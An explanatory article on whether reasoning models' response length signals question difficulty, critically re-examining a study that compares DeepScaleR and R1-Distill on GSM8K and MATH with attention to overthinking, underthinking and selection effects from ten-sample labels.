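# Question difficulty and response length in comparisons of reasoning models

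## What response length measures and what "hard" can mean

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate work before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. The amount they write varies widely between questions, and researchers often treat it as a sign of difficulty. If a model writes 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on one question and 1,000 on another, they infer that the first question was harder.

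*LSPO* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2025) already relies on this inference. It chooses training questions by using the average length of a model's responses as a proxy for how hard the model finds each question. It keeps the questions with the shortest and with fairly long responses and drops the ones in between. Some evidence supports this proxy. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested two reasoning models on MATH500, a set of competition problems that people have graded from level 1 to level 5, and found that response length rose steadily with the level. But *Performative Thinking?* (2025) calls the assumed link between length and difficulty misleading. The disagreement is partly about what "harder" means and partly about what else makes a response long.

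### Tokens, samples and success rates

A reasoning model's response consists of a chain of reasoning followed by an answer that depends on both the question and the chain. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* calls the tokens in the chain "reasoning tokens". Response length is the total number of tokens in the chain and the answer.

Models split text into tokens in different ways, so 1,000 tokens from one model may hold more text than 1,000 from another. For this reason, *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) counts characters in its comparison of ten models. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) counts reasoning steps, separated at line breaks. Differences in tokenization mostly stop being a problem when a study compares a model only with itself.

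The same model also writes responses of different lengths to the same question. It produces text one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one. An unusual draw near the start can lead to a different method, an extra check or an arithmetic slip, and so change the rest of the response. Ten attempts at a question can therefore give ten different texts, some right and some wrong. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, collected ten answers to each question. The share of correct answers is the model's success rate on the question, so seven right out of ten is 70%.

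### Four meanings of difficulty

In the first sense, a question is hard for a model that has a low success rate on it. Su and colleagues call a question easy for a model when all ten of the model's answers are correct, hard when none is, and medium otherwise. For two models, these labels define shared sets, which are easy for both models or hard for both, and advantage sets, on which one model has the better label. This kind of difficulty depends on the model as well as the question, so the same question may stop being hard after the model is retrained. Labeling questions by a model's own answers can also create patterns in those answers, which statisticians call a selection effect.

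Pooled difficulty draws on many models at once. One could simply count how many of them fail, but Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, object that it also matters how capable the failing models are. They use item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form,

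$$\Pr(\text{model } j \text{ solves question } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ the question's difficulty. When the two are equal the chance of success is one half, and one extra unit of ability raises it to about 73%. The gain over plain counting is smaller than the objection suggests. If every model answers every question equally often, this simplest form ranks the questions in the same order as their failure rates and only changes the distances between them. It does more when different models have answered different questions.

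A third meaning leaves models out. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, define the complexity of a question $x$ as the length of its shortest valid solution:

$$\kappa(x) = \min\{\ell(\tau) : v(x, \tau) = 1\}$$

Here $\tau$ is a sequence of elementary computing steps, $\ell(\tau)$ is the number of steps in it, and $v$ is a checker that returns 1 only for a valid solution. Of the four meanings, this one comes closest to intrinsic difficulty, the difficulty of the question itself. But nobody can compute it for most questions, because showing that no shorter solution exists can require searching an exponentially large space. Researchers therefore build questions whose steps they control, for instance by asking a model to apply the same update to a matrix from one to thirty times. The definition also counts a question with a short solution as simple, even if almost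 nobody can find that solution.

Finally there is difficulty for people, which researchers take from expert ratings, school grades, competition levels or the time that people need.

Questions that are hard in one of these senses are often not hard in another. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated pooled difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets and compared it with measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. The correlation between step count and pooled difficulty (1 is perfect agreement in rank and 0 is none) was 0.49 on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K and −0.08 on the competition problems of MATH. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, used 32 models and found somewhat better agreement, with correlations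 of 0.42 for the human-assigned levels of MATH and 0.55 for the ratings of programming problems on the contest site Codeforces. Even with a correlation of 0.55, many questions can be hard for people and easy for models, or the reverse.

The two kinds of difficulty also look different inside the models. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained simple linear readouts on the internal activations of 60 models, which recovered human difficulty labels well but difficulty scores derived from models' performance much less well.

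In an example from Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was given a squaring question and a composite question that asked for a sum and then the square. The model averaged 1,197 tokens on the squaring question and got it right 38% of the time. On the composite question, it averaged 817 tokens and got it right 50% of the time. Inferring from length that the squaring question is harder would be correct if "harder" means a lower success rate, but not if it means more steps, since the composite question needs more.

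Researchers disagree about whether all four measures reflect a single intrinsic difficulty. Kordi and colleagues think they do not, and call difficulty "inherently relative, subjective, and language model-dependent".

### What makes a response long

Suppose a model succeeds less often on the questions where it writes more. The obvious explanation is difficulty. A hard question takes more steps, which lengthen the response and give the model more chances to make a mistake. Difficulty is then a confound, a third factor that makes length and success negatively correlated without either affecting the other. If difficulty were the only cause of the correlation, length would be a good sign of difficulty.

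But length can also cause errors. Each additional step is another chance to make a mistake, and a model can reach the right answer, continue, and end with a wrong one. Caldarella and colleagues found many such cases by stopping models partway and forcing them to answer. When Feng and colleagues deleted abandoned attempts from reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer, accuracy rose substantially, though they removed failed work specifically rather than shortening the reasoning in general. If length has a strong effect on errors, a question can have a low success rate partly because the model writes too much on it. Su and colleagues describe both readings and say they can't tell from the averages which is right. Extra text can also help when the model uses it to check its work.

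Failure can also lengthen a response, because a model may keep generating attempts when none has led to a final answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* that reasoning models used on average 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones, and switched approach far more often in the wrong ones.

Other causes have nothing to do with the question:

- **Training.** Chen, Xu and colleagues retrained the model QwQ-32B-Preview on its own more economical solutions. Its output on MATH500 shrank by 48.6% and its accuracy held. The problems were the same before and after, so at least that much of the original length came from the model's habits.
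- **The effort setting.** OpenAI lets developers choose how much a model reasons, on a scale that can run from "none" to "max", and Anthropic offers a similar control for its Claude models.
- **The token cap.** This is the maximum length that the experimenter allows, about 8,000 tokens in the study by Su and colleagues. A response that reaches the cap breaks off, usually before it gives an answer, and the grader marks it wrong. A low cap thus produces a supply of long wrong answers, and it also hides how long those responses would have become.

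Some recent systems adjust length on purpose. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, Claude in its "adaptive" mode evaluates the complexity of each request and decides how much to think. This strengthens the link between difficulty and length, but length now depends on the model's own estimate of difficulty, which can be wrong.

Of the two questions at the start, a model might get the 6,000-token one right three times in ten and the 1,000-token one nine times in ten. The first question may need more steps. It may instead need no more steps than the second but resemble training problems that came with long solutions, and the model makes mistakes in the extra text. A third possibility is that several responses hit the length cap just before giving an answer. All three explanations fit these lengths and success rates, but interventions could distinguish them. Raising the cap would correct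 many of the wrong answers if the third explanation is right. Making the model write less should raise the success rate if the second is right, and leave it unchanged or lower it if the first is right.

### Three levels of comparison

"Longer responses are less accurate" can be a claim about models, about questions or about repeated answers to one question. These invented figures show how much the three claims can differ. Each model answers each question ten times.

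| | Five shorter answers | Five longer answers | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, question 1 | 5,000 tokens, 1 right | 7,000 tokens, 2 right | 6,000 tokens, 3 right |
| Model A, question 2 | 800 tokens, 4 right | 1,200 tokens, 5 right | 1,000 tokens, 9 right |
| Model B, question 1 | 2,500 tokens, 0 right | 3,500 tokens, 1 right | 3,000 tokens, 1 right |
| Model B, question 2 | 400 tokens, 3 right | 600 tokens, 4 right | 500 tokens, 7 right |

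Between models, length and success are positively correlated. Model A averages 3,500 tokens and gets 12 of 20 right, while model B averages 1,750 and gets 8. Between questions the correlation is negative, since both models write more on question 1 and do worse on it. Within one question it is positive again, and the longer answers do better in every row. Real data can show other combinations of positive and negative correlations.

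This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across groups can vanish or reverse within them. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which studies a different question about language models, the correlation between a model's confidence and its reliance on its written reasoning was −0.97 across languages but −0.01 across items within a language.

Comparisons between models are the weakest guide to the effect of length, because models differ in so many other ways. In tests by Chen, Xu and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 553 tokens on MATH500 and got 75.4% right, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,704 tokens and got 96.4%. This doesn't establish that length caused the gap, since the same study halved another model's output without reducing accuracy. Comparisons between questions hold the model fixed, but difficulty, subject and wording still vary. Comparing a model's attempts at the same question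 holds all of these fixed. However, Wang and Reid (2026) point out in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* that a model can choose an awkward plan in one attempt and a neat one in the next, and the awkward plan makes that attempt both longer and more likely to fail.

### Overthinking and underthinking

Researchers say that a model overthinks when it reasons more than a question needs and underthinks when it reasons less. Chen, Xu and colleagues popularized the term "overthinking" with the question "What is 2 plus 3?" Reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens on it as ordinary language models did. One response reached 5 within 39 tokens but continued to 901, solving the problem thirteen times.

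People agree on how much reasoning 2 plus 3 needs, but for most questions that depends on the definition of need, and definitions differ. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) counts as overthinking any additional tokens that don't improve performance. Caldarella and colleagues cut a response off after each step, force an answer, and measure the need by the first point at which the answer is correct. They stress that the result depends on the model. A forced answer can also be right by luck, which would make the need look too small. They respond that lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, yet models reached a right answer and then lost it less often on those (11%) than on open questions (24%). *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) guards against luck more directly by generating answers repeatedly at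 each stopping point and picking the earliest point with the highest accuracy.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) makes the judgement in advance by choosing one set of questions to test for overthinking and another to test for underthinking. GPT-4.1, which does no separate reasoning, scores 97.1% on the first set and 21.7% on the second.

Underthinking is the more ambiguous term. Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced it for models that drop a promising line of reasoning too early. In one of their examples, the model's first idea, complete after 411 tokens, would have led to the answer, but the model abandoned it and guessed wrongly after 7,681 tokens in total. Su and colleagues use the same word for responses that are too short for a hard question, so the two studies can disagree about whether a very long wrong answer counts as underthinking. The second use also requires evidence that a longer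 response would have succeeded, which is often missing. If a model never answers a question correctly at any length tried, there is no correct response from which to estimate the length needed.

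## Two models on GSM8K and MATH: the shared and advantage sets

Reasoning models write more on the questions they get wrong. In April 2025, Su and colleagues investigated whether this is because the models recognize difficulty or because the extra text causes errors that make a question look hard. They compared how much two models wrote on questions where the models' difficulty labels agreed and on questions where they differed.

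### The two models are close relatives

Both models have 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small even in 2025. R1-Distill is short for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning an existing mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 800,000 examples, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes.

The other model is DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, built by Luo, Tan and colleagues at Berkeley. Su and colleagues call it "R1-Preview", but it isn't a preview of DeepSeek's R1. According to its model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, the group trained it from R1-Distill by reinforcement learning. The model attempted about 40,000 mathematics problems, and each response scored 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong or badly formatted. Training made responses that scored 1 more likely. The group reports that the model's score rose from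 82.8% to 87.8% on MATH500 and from 28.8% to 43.1% on AIME 2024, a harder contest for high-school students.

So the study compares a model with a later version of itself. Fine-tuning normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so token counts are comparable between the two. Because the models differ only in the reinforcement learning, any difference in their behavior on the same question must come from that training or from random sampling.

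The drawback is that agreement between a model and its descendant is weaker evidence that a question is hard. When two unrelated models struggle with the same question, the question itself is probably the reason, but a descendant may struggle because of a tendency it inherited from the earlier model.

### What they asked and how they labeled it

Each model answered each question in GSM8K and MATH ten times, with a cap of about 8,000 tokens. Su and colleagues set the temperature to 1, so the software drew each token with the probability the model gave it. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the likelier tokens. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for its R1 models, to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". At a temperature of 1, some of the long wrong responses may therefore be loops, whose length is weak evidence of how hard the question was.

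The Berkeley group also trained DeepScaleR with tighter limits on response length than DeepSeek used for R1-Distill, which had a limit of 32,768 tokens. DeepScaleR's limit was about 8,000 tokens for the first 1,040 training steps, and the group later raised it to 16,000 and then 24,000.

The counts for the three labels, from easy (ten out of ten correct) to hard (none correct), were:

| Dataset | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Sum |
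|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | DeepScaleR | 4,809 | 2,377 | 287 | 7,473 |
| GSM8K | R1-Distill | 2,118 | 4,967 | 388 | 7,473 |
| MATH | DeepScaleR | 5,354 | 1,424 | 722 | 7,500 |
| MATH | R1-Distill | 3,489 | 3,122 | 889 | 7,500 |

(The paper prints totals of 1,413 and 7,300 for R1-Distill. These must be misprints, because the three labels add up to the same number for both models.)

Reinforcement learning mostly made the model more consistent. The number of easy GSM8K questions more than doubled, while the number of hard ones fell only from 388 to 287. The labels don't follow what people find difficult, since both models have a larger share of easy questions on MATH, which consists of competition problems, than on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school ones. MATH also has the larger share of hard questions.

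Judging by the sums, Su and colleagues almost certainly used the training portions of GSM8K and MATH. *MathScale* (2024) lists 7,473 training questions for GSM8K and 7,498 for MATH, against 1,319 and 5,000 test questions. DeepScaleR may therefore have seen some of these questions before. Its training problems include a collection from a project called STILL, and *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) lists MATH among the sources of that project's training data. Luo, Tan and colleagues checked DeepScaleR's data for overlap with test questions, but that check wouldn't have removed training questions. If DeepScaleR had trained on a question, a short correct response may reflect familiarity.

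### Wrong answers are longer on average

Before comparing the sets, Su and colleagues measured the overall correlation between response length and success for each model and dataset. They report Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman's, which uses only their rank order.

| Dataset | Model | Pearson | Spearman | Tokens, correct | Tokens, incorrect |
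|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | DeepScaleR | −0.53 | −0.37 | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| GSM8K | R1-Distill | −0.16 | −0.22 | 667 | 842 |
| MATH | DeepScaleR | −0.68 | −0.64 | 2,460 | 6,106 |
| MATH | R1-Distill | −0.72 | −0.68 | 2,907 | 6,521 |

On MATH, wrong answers are more than twice as long as right ones for both models, and the correlations are strong. For R1-Distill on GSM8K, the relation is weak. On average, responses are shortest for questions labeled easy and longest for those labeled hard.

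All of these comparisons are between different questions, so they fit both of the initial explanations. The shared and advantage sets are an attempt to tell the two explanations apart.

### The easy sets

Let $E_1$ be the questions that are easy for DeepScaleR and $E_2$ those that are easy for R1-Distill. Three sets follow:

$$E_1 \cap E_2, \qquad E_1 \setminus E_2, \qquad E_2 \setminus E_1$$

The shared-easy set, $E_1 \cap E_2$, contains the questions that both models got right in all ten attempts. DeepScaleR's advantage set, $E_1 \setminus E_2$, contains those that DeepScaleR got right every time and R1-Distill got wrong at least once. R1-Distill's advantage set, $E_2 \setminus E_1$, is the reverse.

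DeepScaleR made no errors on either the shared-easy set or its own advantage set, so failing more often on one set can't explain a difference in the length of its responses. R1-Distill failed on some of the advantage questions, which suggests that they are harder. If DeepScaleR writes longer responses on its advantage set than on the shared-easy set, Su and colleagues infer that the advantage questions are intrinsically harder for it and may need longer reasoning. They reason about R1-Distill in the same way.

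This improves on the overall correlations, in which long responses and wrong answers are mixed together. Here a model's own accuracy is fixed at ten out of ten, while the length of its responses still varies.

The average lengths in tokens were:

| Dataset | Model | Shared-easy | Own advantage set | Other model's advantage set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | DeepScaleR | 1,691 | 2,833 | 2,962 |
| MATH | R1-Distill | 2,323 | 3,126 | 4,012 |
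| GSM8K | DeepScaleR | 1,015 | 1,349 | 1,280 |
| GSM8K | R1-Distill | 597 | 556 | 632 |

On MATH, the prediction holds for both models. DeepScaleR's responses are 68% longer on its own advantage set than on the shared-easy set, and R1-Distill's are 35% longer. On GSM8K, it holds for DeepScaleR, whose responses are 33% longer. R1-Distill's responses are slightly shorter on its advantage set, at 556 tokens compared with 597, but the difference is not statistically significant. If the true averages were equal, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time, which is above the paper's 5% threshold. The other seven differences in the table all meet that threshold.

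Some of the differences have p-values far below the significance threshold, as low as $10^{-279}$. This is partly because the sets are large. Su and colleagues don't report the sets' sizes, but DeepScaleR has 1,865 more easy MATH questions than R1-Distill, so its advantage set must contain at least that many. Even a modest difference would be significant with so many questions, so the percentages are a better guide to how much the models' behavior changes.

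In both datasets, each model also writes longer responses to questions in the other model's advantage set than to those in the shared-easy set. The paper takes this as a sign that a model can recognize that a question is harder even when it can't answer it reliably.

I would put less weight on this comparison because it no longer controls for correctness. On the other model's advantage set, a model's own answers include wrong ones by definition, and wrong answers tend to be long. On MATH, each model's answers are longest on this set. If R1-Distill's right and wrong answers had their usual MATH lengths of 2,907 and 6,521 tokens, it would need to get roughly 31% of its answers wrong to average 4,012. The same calculation for DeepScaleR's average of 2,962 gives about 14%. We don't know the actual error rates on these sets, but neither figure is far-fetched. The increase might therefore come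 entirely from the wrong answers, which leaves open why wrong answers are long, the question the design was meant to settle.

### Does the easy comparison rule out the alternative?

The comparison on a model's own advantage set is stronger, but it doesn't fully rule out the second explanation either. A question is in DeepScaleR's advantage set because R1-Distill got it wrong at least once, and R1-Distill could have made that error because it wrote too much.

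DeepScaleR could write more on its advantage set than on the shared-easy set, as it does in the data, even if the advantage-set questions needed no more reasoning. On some type of question, R1-Distill might write more than it needs to and sometimes make a mistake in the extra text, so these questions would drop out of its easy set. DeepScaleR might have inherited the tendency to write too much on them but, after reinforcement learning, be better at catching mistakes and still get ten out of ten. The questions would then be in DeepScaleR's advantage set, and its responses to them would be longer for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

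This explanation is quite plausible for a model and its descendant, but less so for two unrelated models, which would have had to pick up the same habit separately. It fits the MATH results at least as well as recognized difficulty does, because R1-Distill writes a great deal on DeepScaleR's advantage set.

I still think difficulty is the likelier explanation for much of the increase. Competition problems vary widely in how many steps they take, and I would be surprised if none of that variation showed up in the response lengths. But we can't tell from the comparison how much of the 68% comes from steps the questions need and how much from habits the two models share. The labels are also somewhat noisy, since a model that is right 95% of the time on a question will often get ten out of ten.

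### The hard sets

For the hard labels, let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the sets of questions that DeepScaleR and R1-Distill, respectively, never answered correctly. The shared-hard set is $H_1 \cap H_2$. A model's advantage set now contains the questions that are hard only for the other model, so the order of the subscripts flips. DeepScaleR's advantage set is $H_2 \setminus H_1$, the questions on which R1-Distill failed all ten times and DeepScaleR succeeded at least once. R1-Distill's advantage set is $H_1 \setminus H_2$.

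Su and colleagues expect a model that recognizes difficulty to write more on the shared-hard set, where it always fails, than on its own advantage set, where it sometimes succeeds. It is easier to see what happened if the columns are named after the model that failed:

| Dataset | Model | Hard for DeepScaleR only | Hard for both | Hard for R1-Distill only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | DeepScaleR | 5,240 | 5,846 | 6,646 |
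| MATH | R1-Distill | 5,412 | 6,500 | 7,387 |
| GSM8K | DeepScaleR | 3,827 | 2,752 | 3,077 |
| GSM8K | R1-Distill | 1,492 | 1,253 | 1,001 |

The paper finds no clear pattern in response length. Responses on the shared-hard set are sometimes shorter than those on a model's own advantage set. The paper concludes that models struggle to recognize difficulty once a question is beyond their ability. It suggests that a model may underestimate the question and answer with unwarranted confidence, or may lack the knowledge to attempt a response of the right length. This comparison is the main support for the paper's claim that models "underthink" hard questions.

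On MATH, however, both models' responses are shortest on the questions that only DeepScaleR fails, longer on those that both fail (the shared-hard set), and longest on those that only R1-Distill fails. All four differences from the shared-hard set are significant, though the one between 5,240 and 5,846 is the least certain (p = 0.025, in a study with sixteen such tests).

The prediction that a model writes less on its own advantage set than on the shared-hard set holds for only one of the two models. R1-Distill writes 5,412 tokens on its advantage set (the left-hand column) and 6,500 on the shared-hard set, so the prediction holds. DeepScaleR writes 6,646 tokens on its advantage set (the right-hand column) and 5,846 on the shared-hard set, so the prediction fails. Because the three sets fall in the same order of length for both models, with the shared-hard set in the middle, the prediction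 has to hold for one model and fail for the other. It would be strange to conclude from this that R1-Distill recognizes hard questions and DeepScaleR, the better model, doesn't.

The prediction also compares questions that a model always fails with questions that it sometimes answers correctly, so the model's own accuracy is no longer fixed. To match the logic of the easy sets, the shared-hard set should be compared with the questions that *only* this model fails, since its accuracy is zero on both. On MATH, this better-controlled comparison reverses the result, which is still just as mixed. DeepScaleR writes more on the questions that both models fail than on those that only it fails (5,846 against 5,240), as one would expect if it recognized difficulty, while R1-Distill writes less (6,500 against 7,387).

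Both models may show the same order because the questions that only R1-Distill fails have long solutions. DeepScaleR sometimes completes them and R1-Distill doesn't, perhaps because it reaches the token limit. Its responses there average 7,387 tokens under a cap of about 8,000, so most of them ended at or near the cap. The shared-hard set may be more mixed. It could include questions that need a method neither model can apply, which a model may answer wrongly in a short response. It could also include questions with an error in the answer key, where a short, correct response is marked wrong all twenty times. Both kinds of question would lower the set's average length.

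If this is right, length on MATH tracks how much work a question takes better than it tracks the chance of failure. The two models' lengths reflect something in the questions, or a habit the models share, but not what the labels measure.

The GSM8K results add little evidence. Both models write most on the questions that only DeepScaleR fails, and for each model the result is the opposite of what the authors predicted. But only one of the four differences from the shared-hard set is significant, DeepScaleR's 3,827 tokens versus 2,752. The sets are small, since DeepScaleR has only 287 hard questions on GSM8K.

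### Length rises and then falls as success improves

The three labels are coarse, since "medium" covers everything from one correct answer in ten to nine in ten. Su and colleagues therefore also plotted average length against each success rate. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset (all but R1-Distill on GSM8K), length rises and then falls as the success rate goes up, so the longest responses come on questions that the model occasionally gets right. Length would fall steadily if models simply wrote more on harder questions.

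This is consistent with the finding that hard questions have the longest responses on average. The medium label also includes questions with eight or nine correct answers out of ten, and the short responses to those lower the medium average.

On questions that a model never answers correctly, response lengths are spread over the whole range, while on questions with high success rates they cluster at the short end. A long response is therefore a fairly good sign that a model is struggling, but some of the questions it always gets wrong receive responses of ordinary length.

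The paper also measures perplexity, which is how improbable a model's text is according to the model itself. Low perplexity is often taken as a sign of confidence. Perplexity falls steadily as the success rate rises, except for DeepScaleR on GSM8K, where it first increases between success rates of 0 and 0.2. The paper interprets this as possible overconfidence on the very hardest questions. The pattern appears in only one of four cases, so it is weak evidence that models are generally overconfident on questions beyond their ability.

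The fall in length on very hard questions doesn't seem limited to two small models. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts problems into four levels, from 0 to 3, by how solvable they are, and reports much longer responses from much stronger models. On failed runs, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens at level 0 and 73,900 at level 3. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 79,100 to 54,800, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 31,300 to 19,900. All three also wrote less at level 3 when successful runs were included. The paper attributes this to models giving up on individual lines of reasoning sooner when a problem is very hard. Kimi K2.6 was an exception, going from 59,200 tokens at level 0 to 64,100 at level 3 across all runs.

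### Training the models to write less

If long responses cause many of the errors, making a model write less should raise its accuracy. Su and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this, though mainly to see whether shorter responses would be good enough. They sampled two responses to each question and trained the model to prefer the shorter one, whether or not it was correct. They then tested the model on the separate test questions, with a cap of 32,000 tokens.

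Average response length fell by about 30% to 60%. Accuracy fluctuated during training but stayed within what the authors call an acceptable range. Most of the reduction came from wrong answers, which were longer to begin with, but correct answers also became 10% to 25% shorter.

That last figure is good evidence of overthinking in the everyday sense, since the models could reach correct answers with less text. It also counts somewhat against the idea that length is a major cause of errors, because wrong answers got much shorter and most of them apparently stayed wrong. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of length, because training changes other things too. It might have removed some harmful rambling and some useful checking, with the two effects canceling out.

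### Ten samples, two datasets, one family

Su and colleagues acknowledge that ten answers per question is a small sample, and they suggest using more. *OptimalThinkingBench* used 128 responses per model to find questions on which one model really does better than another, because with fewer the difference may be luck. Su and colleagues also note that their study covers only two datasets and two models, and that they can't tell whether the patterns come from pretraining or from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

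Their data support a stronger claim on this last point than they make, because the models differ only by a round of reinforcement learning. On the shared-easy sets, where both models answer the same questions and are always right, DeepScaleR writes 70% more than R1-Distill on GSM8K and 27% less on MATH. Later training alone was therefore enough to change response length substantially, in either direction.

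## How labels based on a model's own answers select the questions

The shared and advantage sets depend on labels, and each label depends on only ten answers. Another ten answers would change the labels of many questions. The questions whose labels could easily have been different are concentrated in the advantage sets, which can make responses there longer even when neither model has an advantage. If the label changes were spread evenly across the sets, they would only add noise to the comparison.

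### How stable a label from ten answers is

A model's true success rate on a question, $p$, is the share of correct answers it would give over an unlimited number of attempts. The share of correct answers in a batch of ten estimates $p$. Su and colleagues call a question easy when all ten answers are right, which happens with probability $p^{10}$ because the attempts are independent.

If a second model has the same true success rate, the chance that exactly one of the two gets ten out of ten is

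$$2\,p^{10}\,(1 - p^{10})$$

This chance is highest when $p^{10}$ is one half, which corresponds to a true success rate of about 0.93.

| True success rate | Chance of the label "easy" | Chance that two equally good models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

A question that both models get right 93% of the time has an even chance of being in one of the two advantage sets. Questions that both get right 99% of the time mostly go to the shared-easy set, and questions at 50% almost never get an easy label from either model. The advantage sets therefore consist mostly of questions that the models usually get right but sometimes get wrong.

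Ten correct answers out of ten are also weak evidence that a model always solves a question, since a model with a true success rate of 74% gets that result one time in twenty. The label "hard" has the same weakness. When two models have the same true success rate on a question, their labels differ most often if that rate is about 7%, so the questions that are "hard" for only one model will include many that both solve about once in fifteen attempts.

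Sampling more answers per question doesn't simply remove the problem, because the easy label requires every answer to be correct, and that is less likely with more answers. A question with a true success rate of 0.99 gets the easy label 90% of the time with ten answers but only 28% of the time with 128. "Easy" therefore means different things in studies that sample different numbers of answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the same three labels with eight answers per question.

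These errors matter little for some purposes, such as filtering training questions, where a mistake loses one useful question or wastes some computing on a useless one. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), its developers drew sixteen answers to each mathematics question before reinforcement learning and dropped the questions that the model always or never got right, because under their training method a model learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores. A 7-billion-parameter model got 32.4% of the questions right every time and 21.4% wrong every time. For a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the shares were 42.0% and 20.7%.

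Errors do more harm when researchers study the selected questions as a distinct type. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) audits a published set of hard training questions. The set was built by applying a cutoff to the success counts in each of several runs and then combining the results. Single runs selected between 145 and 150 questions, but the combined set has 74. According to the audit, a question has to be far below the cutoff to remain selected across several noisy runs, so combining runs changes which part of the difficulty range the set represents. The paper also does not treat the selected questions as impossible for the model.

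The shared-easy set forms in much the same way. A question must pass two noisy tests to enter it, so the set mostly contains questions that are very likely to pass both, and many borderline questions end up in the advantage sets.

### Two identical models with an "advantage" each

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Models A and B are identical. They face 800 questions on which the true success rate is 0.99 and responses average 1,000 tokens, and 200 questions on which the true success rate is 0.9 and responses average 2,000 tokens. Each model answers each question ten times. On average, the labels then sort the questions as follows (the counts are rounded):

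| Set | 1,000-token questions | 2,000-token questions | Total | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 654 | 24 | 679 | 1,036 |
| Easy for A only | 69 | 45 | 115 | 1,396 |
| Easy for B only | 69 | 45 | 115 | 1,396 |
| Easy for neither | 7 | 85 | 92 | 1,921 |

Each model writes about 35% more on its own advantage set than on the shared-easy set, even though neither model has an advantage over the other. The 2,000-token questions make up 20% of all the questions, but 4% of the shared-easy set and 40% of each advantage set.

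R1-Distill's responses on MATH also became 35% longer, but the match comes from the choice of numbers. If the longer responses averaged 3,000 tokens, the increase would be 67%, close to DeepScaleR's 68%. A model's responses can therefore be much longer on its advantage set even when the models don't really differ.

If both models answered all thousand questions again, only about 14% of A's advantage questions would again be easy for A and not for B, compared with 11% for a question picked at random from the thousand. Both models would get about 95% of their new answers right on A's advantage set and 99% on the shared-easy set. The comparison of easy sets therefore holds a model's accuracy constant, as intended, only within the batch of answers that produced the labels.

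In this example, readers could still correctly infer that the advantage questions are harder on average. They take longer because they are harder for both models. It would be wrong to infer that A is better at them than B, or that they are as easy for A as the shared questions.

Using the same ten answers to label a question and to measure length adds another distortion. Suppose that on the 2,000-token questions, right answers average 1,800 tokens and wrong ones 3,800. A batch of ten right answers then averages 1,800 tokens, while a batch with at least one wrong answer averages about 2,107. A model that happened to get all ten right would seem to write more concisely than its twin on the same question. This may be part of the reason that, in three of the four combinations of model and dataset in the real data, the model writes more on the other model's advantage set than on its own.

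### The same numbers with the cause reversed

So far the 200 questions have been harder, and the models have written more because of it. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 questions take the same number of steps, but that something in the wording of the 200 sets off a habit of rechecking. The models reach an answer in 1,000 tokens, as on the other questions, and this answer is right 99% of the time. They then write another 1,000 tokens, in which they replace one in eleven of their right answers with a wrong one. That brings the success rate down to 0.9:

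$$0.99 \times \tfrac{10}{11} = 0.90$$

The success rates and average lengths are the same as before, so the table doesn't change. But in this version, the questions have a low success rate because the responses are long. Comparing average lengths on the sets can't distinguish the two versions, no matter how many questions the sets contain.

Both the reversed version and the difficulty version need an additional assumption to explain a success rate of 90% rather than 99%. If mistakes came at a steady rate per token, doubling the length would lower the success rate from 99% to only about 98%. The reversed version therefore has to assume that rechecking is about nine times as likely to introduce a mistake as the original solution. In the difficulty version, twice as many steps of the same kind would also give about 98%, so the steps on the 200 questions have to be harder as well as more numerous.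 The real data may well reflect a mix of the two explanations.

### Why the real models are not identical

Luck affects two identical models equally, so their easy sets should be about the same size. On MATH, however, DeepScaleR has 1,865 more easy questions than R1-Distill, and its advantage set contains at least that many questions.

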